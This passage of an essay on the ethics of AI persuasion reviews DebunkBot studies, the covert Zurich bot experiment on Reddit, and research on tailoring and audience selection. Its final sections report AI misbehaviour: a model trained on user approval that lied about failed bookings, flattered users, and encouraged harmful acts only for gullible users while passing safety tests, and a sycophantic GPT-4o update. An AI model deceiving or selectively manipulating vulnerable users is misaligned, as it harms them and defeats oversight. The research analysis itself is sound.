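Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points in one study and 14.6 in another, where a control group moved by 1.4. When the chatbot could not use evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Halving the length of its replies or presenting the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference, although the study could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 6 or 7 points. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons lowered belief roughly four fifths as much as a full conversation. These results suggest that the chatbot persuaded people mostly by giving them reasons, as Mitchell and Douglas's definition requires.

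The method also works for falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue for or against it. GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. Participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against the theory, and found it more collaborative and no more biased. A listener's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a persuader has treated her well. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to about 4.6 points, and a later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

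Even accurate debunking may leave people no better at judging the next claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) states this conclusion in its title. Correcting a stranger's belief helps her more when she also gets help checking the next claim.

### Participants who argued back

Claire Wardle, Pete Brown and David Scales reread the transcripts of the 2024 experiment to see how people had resisted. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026), they report that resistance was central to the conversations of the participants most invested in their theories. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Another was sick of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

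Wardle and her co-authors worry that such exchanges strengthened the beliefs they were meant to weaken, and that people who decided liberals had programmed the chatbot might come to distrust all chatbots. The quotations show that some participants were angry, but not how many, or whether their beliefs hardened. *Just the Facts* gives a rough idea of the numbers. Of 1,058 participants who explained their reaction to a chatbot that was free to use evidence, 474 ended with the same confidence in their theory or more. Confidence fell on average, but not for this large minority, some of whom plainly resented the attempt to persuade them.

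### Bots on r/changemyview

Unlike these participants, the members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, had not signed up for a study. People post an opinion there, ask others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. In April 2025 the moderators announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly been posting AI-written replies for months. The researchers had told the moderators only after the experiment was over.

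The researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments. For some replies, the language model received only the opinion it was answering. For others, it also received the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a second model from the author's posting history. A third set came from a model trained on comments that had already earned deltas. Some comments included invented biographies. One account claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

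In a draft paper, the researchers said that their comments had earned deltas three to six times as often as those of human users. A delta means that someone arguing about a subject she cared about said she had changed her mind, which is a more realistic measure than a slider in a survey. But users may also award deltas out of courtesy to someone who seems to have suffered, and the researchers, unlike Costello's team, did not check later whether the change lasted.

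The moderators complained to the university that the researchers had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, had never asked permission, and had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee. They wanted the university to apologise and to oppose publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks small. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

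Wardle and her co-authors call the experiment unethical and cite the university's quick response as a sign that such research cannot be tolerated. Their interpretation gives the university too much credit, given its first answer.

### Consent to persuasion and consent to the persuader

The researchers correctly stressed that everyone they answered had asked for counterarguments. This answers a common objection, that strangers lack standing to try to change people's minds. A person who posts on r/changemyview gives other members standing to disagree with her, but she expects those members to be people.

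Costello and his co-authors made a point of telling DebunkBot's participants that they were talking to an AI. But they also told participants that the AI was neutral, while instructing it to change their minds. *Just the Facts* reproduces the wording used in the later experiments, which described the purpose as seeing "how humans and AI can engage around complicated topics". Unlike the Reddit users, who had agreed to be persuaded but not by a chatbot, these participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot but not to be persuaded by it.

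The Zurich experiment used an invented story of being raped to support an opinion. Mitchell and Douglas count only facts as reasons, so in their sense a reader who changed her mind because of that story had received no reason at all. A defender of the experiment could say that a good reason is equally good whoever gives it. That is true of a fact anyone can look up, but a personal story like this one is evidence only if the speaker lived through it.

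If the bots had stuck to public facts and hadn't claimed personal histories, the users would have had a weaker complaint, but still a real one. Galley borrows the philosopher Colin Marshall's idea of "rationality respect", which requires people to offer one another reasons and to be open to learning from the reasons they receive. A user who spends half an hour on a careful reply usually hopes that the other person might change their mind too, but there is no one to persuade if software wrote the comment.

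The Zurich researchers said that disclosing their use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. If they meant that users would have refused to take part, their explanation counts against them, because they used deception to get something that users would have withheld. By Jongepier and Wieland's test, the researchers also used people merely as a means, because they did not make the experiment conditional on anyone's consent.

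*Just the Facts* suggests that debunkers lose little persuasive power by being honest about their aim. When the researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the 10.9 points in the standard version. An earlier study by Boissin and colleagues found similar effects whether participants believed they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. However, these participants were paid volunteers with a reason to stay until the end, whereas a Reddit user who sees the label "written by AI" can scroll past. Disclosure might therefore reduce persuasion much more on Reddit, but only because users would be making a choice that the researchers there had taken from them.

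In 2024 Costello and his co-authors proposed that AI-powered accounts could reply to people who share conspiracy theories on social media. People who post a claim in public cannot reasonably object when a stranger contradicts it in public, where they and everyone else can answer. Their consent isn't needed, just as a speaker's consent isn't needed for a reply at a council meeting. They could fairly object if the account hid that it was run by AI, or if software with unlimited time followed them from post to post. The paper's other suggestion, an AI-written summary that appears when people search for a conspiracy theory and invites them to respond, is easier to defend because they decide whether to start the conversation.

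### Whether offering reasons can be an insult

Even an honest chatbot that a person has agreed to talk to might treat her disrespectfully. The philosopher George Tsai argued in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. As Galley sets out the argument, it is so when three things are true together:

1. The persuader acts because he distrusts the other person's capacity to gather and weigh evidence for her own good.
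2. He conveys that distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. He intrudes on her deliberation, so that she cannot engage with the reasons independently and make the decision her own.

In Tsai's example, a father learns that his daughter Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. He wants her to choose law and doubts that she will think the decision through. She has a month to decide, but that same evening he presents her with income statistics, job placement figures and testimonials, and he is not open to hearing that he is wrong. Even if all the figures are accurate, he has given her his reasons before she could look for her own.

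Galley thinks that keeping silent can be just as paternalistic as arguing. Claire's father acts on his distrust by arguing, while David, the professor, acts on his by not sharing his evidence on vaccines with Rebecca, the waitress. David does this because he trusts his own judgment of Rebecca's competence over hers.

Galley draws on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin to explain how this can be paternalism even though David does nothing to Rebecca and is not acting for her good. In Shiffrin's example, a woman refuses to help a man with a carpentry project because she thinks he depends too much on help. If she gave him this reason and he agreed, she would respect his judgment. By simply refusing, she substitutes her judgment for his. Shiffrin also holds that paternalism can concern anything properly under a person's control, not just their welfare, and Galley adds that this includes forming their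 own moral views.

Tsai and Galley both attribute the fault to David's distrust of Rebecca, though their accounts together seem to imply that he insults her whether or not he speaks. Galley's solution is to change the kind of distrust. David should assume that Rebecca has made an error, such as relying on a bad source, rather than that she can't reason about vaccines. He has to think she is mistaken, or he would have no reason to persuade her. If he thinks only that, he can offer his evidence as he would to a colleague.

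Galley also replies to Tsai that each of his conditions comes in degrees. Claire's father could have mentioned one article she might have missed, admitted that the choice was hers, and listened to her answer. This is good advice, but it does not refute Tsai, because a father who followed it would no longer fit Tsai's example. The two disagree less than they appear to, since Tsai shows that someone can offer true reasons in a way that takes over another person's thinking, and Galley shows that this is no excuse for giving up on that person.

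By Galley's standard, the idea behind DebunkBot is quite respectful, because Costello and his co-authors expected believers to respond to good evidence when much of their field assumed they wouldn't. The instructions they gave the chatbot were less respectful, because the chatbot, like Claire's father, had a fixed conclusion, and no argument from a participant could have changed its assignment.

Tsai's worry about intrusion depends largely on timing. Someone who has believed for thirty years that the CIA shot President Kennedy has had plenty of time to think about it. But Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, had a chatbot argue with people within days of two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in conspiracy theories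 fell about 7 points more than in a control group and about 6 points more than among people who read a list of the known facts.

These participants were closer to Claire's position, because they were still working out what had happened. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it did with older theories, and more often advised caution and asked open questions. That leaves a person room to deliberate, and it is the right approach if a persuader has to speak so early.

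### Passing people over when time is short

Galley does not ask anyone to argue with everyone who is wrong, which nobody has time to do. He excuses people who are in a hurry, who know too little to make the case, who find it hard to challenge strangers, or who think two worldviews differ too deeply for argument to reconcile them. A persuader need not engage with a repugnant view if doing so would cause him real distress. The persuader should also consider the other person. If Rebecca had six tables of hungry football fans to serve, David would be right to leave her alone, and he might owe her that even in an empty diner, because she is at work. If she came to his lecture, he could argue with her freely.

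A persuader with limited time may therefore pass people over, but lack of time can also hide a worse reason. Suppose David has one free evening, and could spend it with Rebecca or with a neighbour who has a few doubts about vaccines. He chooses the neighbour because that conversation will be easier. We can check his reason by imagining that he had a second free evening. Lack of time was his reason if he would spend that evening with Rebecca, but not if he would still avoid her because he thinks she cannot follow an argument.

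The same question applies to Mitchell's candidate, Peter, who sends nothing to voters whom no argument would convince. Some of these voters have reasonable objections to his policies, and he does not insult them by leaving them alone. He thinks others cannot follow his arguments. On Galley's view, he wrongs this second group, at least slightly, even though he sends nothing to either group.

People who write others off may also be bad at predicting who will listen. In the 2024 experiment, belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 fell by about 12 points more than in the control group. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.8 points relative to controls among people who rated their theory as very important to them, and by 14.7 among everyone else, though the gap could be due to chance. On these figures, an hour spent with a committed believer achieves about two thirds as much as an hour with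 someone less committed. This is a reason to start with the less committed, but not to treat the others as hopeless. Rebecca might not have changed her mind, since a conversation in a diner differs from a paid survey, but David gave up on her without asking any questions.

Chatbots weaken some of the usual excuses for not trying to persuade someone. In an interview published by To Vima, Rand advises anyone who wants to talk a friend out of a conspiracy theory to practise on DebunkBot first or, better still, to hand the friend a phone and let the chatbot do the "cognitive labor" of finding evidence. Someone who knows too little to make the case can thus get help in minutes. A company with enough computing power could argue with everyone at once, so it could not use lack of time as an excuse for leaving anyone out.

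Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) presented the chatbot as a relief for readers who would rather not talk to an uncle with strange ideas about 9/11. Galley would not object to a nephew who hands his uncle the phone because he is tired of the subject. But if the nephew does it because he thinks his uncle is not worth reasoning with, he has still passed his uncle over. The uncle may hear better arguments than his nephew could have given, but he loses the chance to change his nephew's mind.

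## Experiments on tailoring the message and choosing the listener

DebunkBot's designers chose participants who believed a conspiracy theory, and the chatbot answered each participant's own reasons for believing it. Its success therefore doesn't show how much tailoring the message helped and how much choosing the audience did. Other experiments, which allow each to be examined separately, suggest that tailoring adds little. Choosing the listener could add much more, but nobody has yet shown that persuaders can reliably identify responsive people in advance.

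### How much tailoring adds

The largest test of tailoring is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues, in more than 91,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

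The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest was to give the model the participant's first rating and written explanation of it. They also trained models on conversations labelled with participants' views, age, gender and party, and used the same data to pick the most promising of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

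| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 |
| Picking the reply that a second model rates most persuasive | 2.32 for open-source models, 0.63 for commercial ones |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
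| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.50 |

These figures are only roughly comparable because their baselines differ, but personalisation ranks lowest. However, instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller experiments, run in 2024 with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position on immigration or on whether teachers should bring their own political views into the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, some read one written for them, and two more groups had a conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. Each approach moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither personalisation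 nor conversation did clearly better than the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain of half a point, which makes the two teams' results on tailoring compatible.

### Why some studies found more

In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, published in 2025, people debated either GPT-4 or another person. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, which describes the preprint, reports that participants had 81.7 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view when the opponent was GPT-4 with access to their personal information than when it was a human.

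The 81.7 per cent increase sounds enormous next to 0.43 points, partly because it is a change in odds. If half the people who debated a human had moved towards their opponent, it would mean that 64.5 per cent of those who debated the personalised GPT-4 did so. More importantly, the comparison is with humans, so the figure includes everything else that makes GPT-4 a better debater. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data. Without the data it still beat humans, but by much less, so tailoring may have helped. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made that comparison directly and with far more people, so their estimate of the effect is better.

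As Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Tailored to you*, an older study by Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages to suit people's personalities or politics. People rated these messages as more persuasive than generic ones and were willing to pay or donate more, but someone can rate a message as persuasive without changing her mind. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities were more persuasive, though *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) notes that the individual effects were small. That is close to what Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found.

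Tailoring might work too slowly for a ten-minute experiment to detect. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. Some of the chatbots had access to earlier conversations or to survey answers about the person. Participants' sense of closeness to the chatbot and their view of its usefulness changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it had this information. Personalisation did affect how they felt about seeking advice and sharing information. The study wasn't about political persuasion, and five days is still short, so it only slightly weakens the worry that tailoring works slowly.

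### One message, different listeners

Choosing whom to persuade can matter even if tailoring the message does little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that personalisation depends on different people responding differently to different messages, and they take its weakness as evidence that such differences are small. Selection can work without those differences. Suppose Nora has two drafts of her letter, and either would persuade Amina while neither would persuade Amina's neighbour. Nora gains a supporter by writing to Amina rather than the neighbour, whichever draft she sends.

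In their data, the average effect across conditions was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 points for those who had disagreed at the start. A persuader who asked one question beforehand and spoke only to opponents would therefore gain an extra 5.8 points per conversation, more than thirteen times what personalisation added. Part of this gap exists because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale, and a rise from 20 to 35 does not turn an opponent into a supporter. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), 48 per cent of people who opposed a policy before talking to an AI supported it afterwards, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders.

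Disagreement is a fairly respectable reason to choose someone to persuade, because the persuader at least gives an opponent the chance to answer. Weak resistance to persuasion is a worse reason. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that might indicate weak resistance. They had 770 Italians talk to one of four language models once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views. Those who reported more change tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy effortful thinking.

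A statistical model using these traits, along with other facts about the participants and their conversations, explained about 34 per cent of the variation in reported change. Its typical error was about 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 31 points for guessing the average for everyone, so it would still often be badly wrong about a particular person. A simpler model explained only 17 per cent of the variation from measured characteristics.

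The title is too strong. All participants talked to a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how much their answers would have varied anyway. The study also relied on people's own reports that they had changed their minds, and someone who trusts AI may be quicker to credit it with changing hers. Participants' confidence in their original arguments mostly stayed the same. The word "only" in the title is also hard to reconcile with the results of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups they examined. Its lead was only slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more).

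The traits that Carrillo and colleagues identified also differ morally as reasons for choosing a listener. Someone who picks listeners for their trust in chatbots is probably counting on them not to check the chatbot's claims. But people who enjoy thinking hard may change their minds because they took the argument seriously, which is what an honest persuader should want.

### Facebook advertisements in Texas

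These experiments all used volunteers, most of them paid. *The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout* (Haenschen, 2022) reports a test of advertisements on people who had not volunteered, using official records to see whether they voted. Haenschen worked with Progress Texas, a progressive group, during the 2018 American midterm elections. The group chose 871,479 young registered voters who seemed likely to share its views but unlikely to vote. Haenschen randomly assigned 40,000 of them to each of four topics: abortion rights, healthcare, immigration and gun control. Progress Texas ran advertisements on these topics for seven weeks, and everyone else was in the control group.

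Overall, the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, but those about abortion rights raised it by 1.66 percentage points in competitive congressional districts. Only 6,164 of the people assigned to that topic lived in such districts, so the increase amounts to about 100 extra voters.

Haenschen then looked at women and men separately, which she had not planned to do. In the competitive districts, turnout rose by 1.86 points among women and 1.42 points among everyone else, though the second increase could be due to chance. These figures are too close to show that women responded more than men, although she describes the effect as concentrated among women. The contrast was clearer in strongly Republican counties, where turnout rose by 1.63 points among women and 0.20 points among everyone else.

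This is stronger evidence that some listeners are more responsive than others, and weaker evidence that a campaign can find them. Progress Texas did not know in advance which topic would work or where, and it ran just as many advertisements on the three topics that had no effect. Facebook also chose among the people on the lists. It showed the advertisements to only about 35 to 40 per cent of them, and its software tends to favour people it predicts will respond. Neither Haenschen nor Progress Texas could see whom Facebook had picked.

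### Opinions and signatures

Campaigners usually want people to act as well as agree. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), tested whether chatbots could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a petition website. In two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with the chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

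The researchers had used several models and persuasive strategies, so they could check whether the versions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They found no evidence of this. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a good reason not to use shifts on an opinion scale to predict what people will do.

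It also matters for choosing an audience. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. So if Nora wants to change minds about the pipes, she should write to people who doubt that the work is worth the money. If she wants signatures, she should write to Tom, and the more she cares about signatures, the less reason she has to talk to anyone who disagrees.

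### A thousand conversations

A calculation with invented numbers shows why selection could matter so much more than tailoring. Suppose a conversation raises the chance that a listener ends up supporting a policy. For one fifth of the population it raises the chance by 10 percentage points, and for everyone else by 1.25. The average effect is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 3 points.

A persuader who talks to 1,000 people at random therefore changes about 30 minds. If tailoring adds half a point to each conversation, he changes 35. If he skips the tailoring and talks to 1,000 people from the responsive fifth, he changes 100.

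He would rarely have a perfect list, but he doesn't need one.

| How he chooses 1,000 listeners | Responsive people among them | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 30 |
| At random, with tailored arguments | 200 | 35 |
| From a list slightly better than chance | 257 | 35 |
| From a list that is right half the time | 500 | 56 |
| From a perfect list | 1,000 | 100 |

Raising the share of responsive people on a list from 20 to about 26 per cent has as much effect as the tailoring. So even a poor way of choosing listeners could work better than very sophisticated tailoring.

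The advantage depends on conversations being scarce. In a town of 5,000 adults, a persuader who could talk to everyone would change 150 minds, and one who talked only to the responsive fifth would change 100. Chatbots make conversations cheap, but people still have to agree to have them. AISI, a British government institute, helped run the 707-issue study, and its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, says it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy discussions outside an experiment. If few would, a persuader still has to decide whom to approach.

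The example also assumes that a fifth of people respond eight times as strongly as the rest, which nobody has established. If everyone responded equally, even the best list would work no better than a random one.

### How to test whether persuaders can find the responsive fifth

A convincing test would need two rounds. In the first, researchers would record what a campaign could plausibly know about a large group of people, then randomly choose half of them to receive the message. They would compare the two halves to train a model that predicts whom the message persuades. They need the half who receive nothing because a model trained only on recipients would mostly identify people who were going to agree anyway.

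In the second round, the researchers would use the finished model to pick the most promising fifth of a new group. They would again send the message to a random half of that fifth and a random half of the rest. If the message has a much larger effect in the chosen fifth, the model works. By a rough calculation, 10,000 people would be enough to detect a gap the size of the one in the example, but testing a weaker model would take many more.

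Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used a similar design to study tailoring. He randomly assigned each person to see one of five advertisements attacking Joe Biden, and used people's reactions to train a model that predicted how favourably a person would view Biden after seeing a particular advertisement. To study selection, one would keep the advertisement the same and predict who should see it.

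Haenschen's experiment could serve as the first round of a test. The second round would send the abortion advertisements to women in Republican counties at another election to see whether turnout rose again. Carrillo and colleagues' study could not serve as a first round because it had no group without a chatbot. Ideally, a test would also measure what people do and check their opinions again later, since only about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect in the 707-issue study remained after a month.

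Campaigns may have run tests like this and kept the results private. A company whose software learns from users' reactions might also find its most responsive users without trying to.

### Whether a weak effect makes targeting less wrong

Some objections to targeting do depend on how well it works. Harm to the listener is one of Mitchell and Douglas's five wrong-making features, and a campaign that misleads three people in a thousand does less harm than one that misleads thirty. Harm to people who never received the message also depends on how well targeting works. If a private letter to Ellen cannot change her decision, the school parents lose little except the chance to reply.

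An attempt to persuade someone can be disrespectful even if it fails. If Walter throws Nora's letter away, she has still chosen him because she thought grief would make him say yes. A worse example comes from University of Wisconsin research on Facebook advertisements that discouraged voting. Some of them, PsyPost reports, told people that they could vote by text message, and non-White voters in closely contested states received a disproportionate share of the advertisements. According to On Wisconsin's *How Ads Suppress Voter Turnout*, people who saw such advertisements were 1.9 per cent less likely to vote. That estimate relies on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment, so it may be wrong. But a sponsor who told someone she could vote by text wronged her even if she didn't believe it and went to the polls.

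A low average can also hide a large effect on a few people. In the invented example, the average of 3 points would reassure a regulator who didn't know that the persuader had sought out people who would move by 10. If those people were all recently bereaved, the message's small effect on everyone else would not weaken their complaint.

Small effects can also decide a close election. In a competitive district with 20,000 people like those in Haenschen's experiment, a 1.66-point increase in turnout would add about 330 voters, enough to elect a candidate who is 200 votes behind if nearly all of them support her. A campaign that doesn't know how close the result will be can't excuse its advertisements by saying they probably won't matter, since it runs them because they might.

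Weak effects also undermine part of the case for targeting. If tailoring wins a persuader five extra people in a thousand, he has little benefit to weigh against using the personal data he says he needs to make his arguments effective. He can't consistently claim that targeting is both too valuable to give up and too weak to worry about. Targeting can still be defended as a way to save money, because that defence doesn't require the message to be any more persuasive.

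A strong effect also doesn't show that a persuader has done anything wrong. Amina may respond strongly to Nora's letter because nobody had told her about the pipes, and Walter because he can't face refusing. If Nora discovered that a fifth of the town was unusually responsive, she would have to find out why before writing to more of them. She couldn't tell from the size of the response, but a map of the lead pipes would help.

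## A language model that learned which users it could manipulate

A company that trains a chatbot on its users' approval may never ask why some users respond more strongly than others. The training makes the chatbot repeat whatever users liked, and some users like replies that are bad for them.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a language model on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users would reward harmful replies, the model learned to give harmful replies to those users and treat the others properly.

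### Training on approval

Developers usually train chatbots partly on ratings from people they pay. Ordinary users give ratings, such as a thumbs-up, for free, and a chatbot they rate highly will probably keep its customers.

To see what a model would learn from such ratings, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users. The training went in rounds:

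1. The model talks to many simulated users.
2. The users approve or disapprove of its replies.
3. The researchers adjust the model so that it produces more replies like those the users liked best, and fewer like those they disliked most.
4. The adjusted model talks to more users, and the cycle starts again.

The researchers trained the model in four settings, stopping when approval stopped rising. In one, users wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. In a third, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers admit that this third setting was unrealistic, because the simulated users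 who went ahead always had a good time and rated the model more highly afterwards.

In the fourth setting, which resembled therapy, users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them, and gave them advice on how to do it.

Most people who take such a problem to a therapist would not reward that reply. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and approved when it supported their harmful wishes. The others made their own decisions and preferred honest advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to advise the rest sensibly. The researchers showed one trained model two users whose descriptions were almost identical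 except for these traits, and it gave the harmful reply only to the gullible one.

Williams and colleagues got similar results when they left out any statement that the gameable users were gullible, so the model could rely on other differences between the groups. This matters because real users do not introduce themselves as gullible.

### How approval picks out the vulnerable

An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose independent users give honest advice an average score of 0.8 and encouragement 0, while gameable users give honest advice 0.3 and encouragement 1.

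| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Advises everyone honestly | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.020 |
| Advises independent users honestly and encourages gameable ones | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.804 |

The last policy scores highest. Its advantage over honesty is small, but the score doesn't penalize it. The model's replies vary at random, so some are slightly more indulgent than usual. If people who write in a certain way approve of the indulgent replies and other people don't, each round of training makes the model more indulgent with the first group only. This can happen without the developer defining weakness, looking for it or wanting to exploit it.

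Researchers who study persuasion have struggled to predict which people will respond most. A model trained on approval can learn this from many conversations and ratings, without a theory of susceptibility.

A chatbot answers whoever opens the app, so it does not choose its users the way Nora chose Walter. However, it does select which users receive the message that taking drugs is a good idea. It also tailors its reply to the user. Selecting an audience and tailoring a message are hard to separate when the same program writes the message and determines who receives it.

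Training on ratings from paid raters carries less of this risk. A model normally has no information about the rater who will judge a reply, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but not tricks that work on one kind of rater. Users reveal details about themselves in conversation, and the details that help a chatbot give someone better advice also help it learn which tricks will work on her.

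### Why the average score looked fine

If the model harms every gameable user and nobody else, 98 per cent of its conversations are harmless. Someone who reads 50 of its conversations at random has about a 36 per cent chance of finding no harmful ones.

Standard safety tests can do even worse, because they may not include anyone like the gameable users. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2 per cent of the therapy users were gameable, there was no difference from the original model.

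Complaints will not reveal the problem either, because the users whom the model harms are the ones who press the thumbs-up button, and the company counts them as satisfied. Walter, by contrast, might have told his daughter that he regretted giving Nora money.

An AI judge that read conversations from training could usually recognise the harmful therapy replies, but it often missed subtler harmful replies in the booking and advice settings. Outsiders could not run this check on a commercial chatbot because they do not have the company's conversations.

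### Remedies that failed

The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety training, in which the model learns from examples of good and bad replies. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, the therapy model remained almost as harmful, but its scores on the standard tests improved. That is worse than no effect, because a company that saw the better scores would release the model with more confidence.

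The researchers also had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried several versions, including one that followed a list of written principles and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the therapy setting, the model could still learn to be harmful from borderline replies that the judge had let through. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder for them to detect. A traveller with no ticket will discover the lie at the airport, but she may never suspect that the chatbot brought up the weather in New York because it could not book her flight.

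The experiment's obvious weakness is that its users were simulated. The gameable users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers had instructed the software to play them that way, so the results don't show how many such people exist. They do show that the group need not be large for a model to learn to manipulate it. Williams and colleagues found similar harm after training Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had about three times as many parameters as Llama, but all of these models are small by today's standards.

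### What happened with real users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and people in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

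This is good evidence that approval from real users can teach a model to flatter, and that ordinary tests can miss the flattery. The updated model seems to have flattered people generally, so this isn't evidence of targeting. However, a chatbot that agrees with everyone does the most harm to people with dangerous plans, even if it never learns to identify them.

Google DeepMind has since tested manipulation on real people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider questions about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed the questions with a model that had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group of these participants and not to deceive the other. A control group read cards that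 also favoured one side. Afterwards the participants could act on their views, for example by committing money.

The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between subjects and between countries. The number of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often the model succeeded, so a company cannot measure the danger by counting tactics in transcripts alone. The measure of success also included people who changed their minds because of honest arguments.

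The study was not designed to find a vulnerable minority and would have had trouble finding one. If 2 per cent of the participants were like the gameable users, there were about 200 of them. If they were spread evenly over nine studies with three groups each, each group had only seven or eight.

### Teenagers who felt insecure

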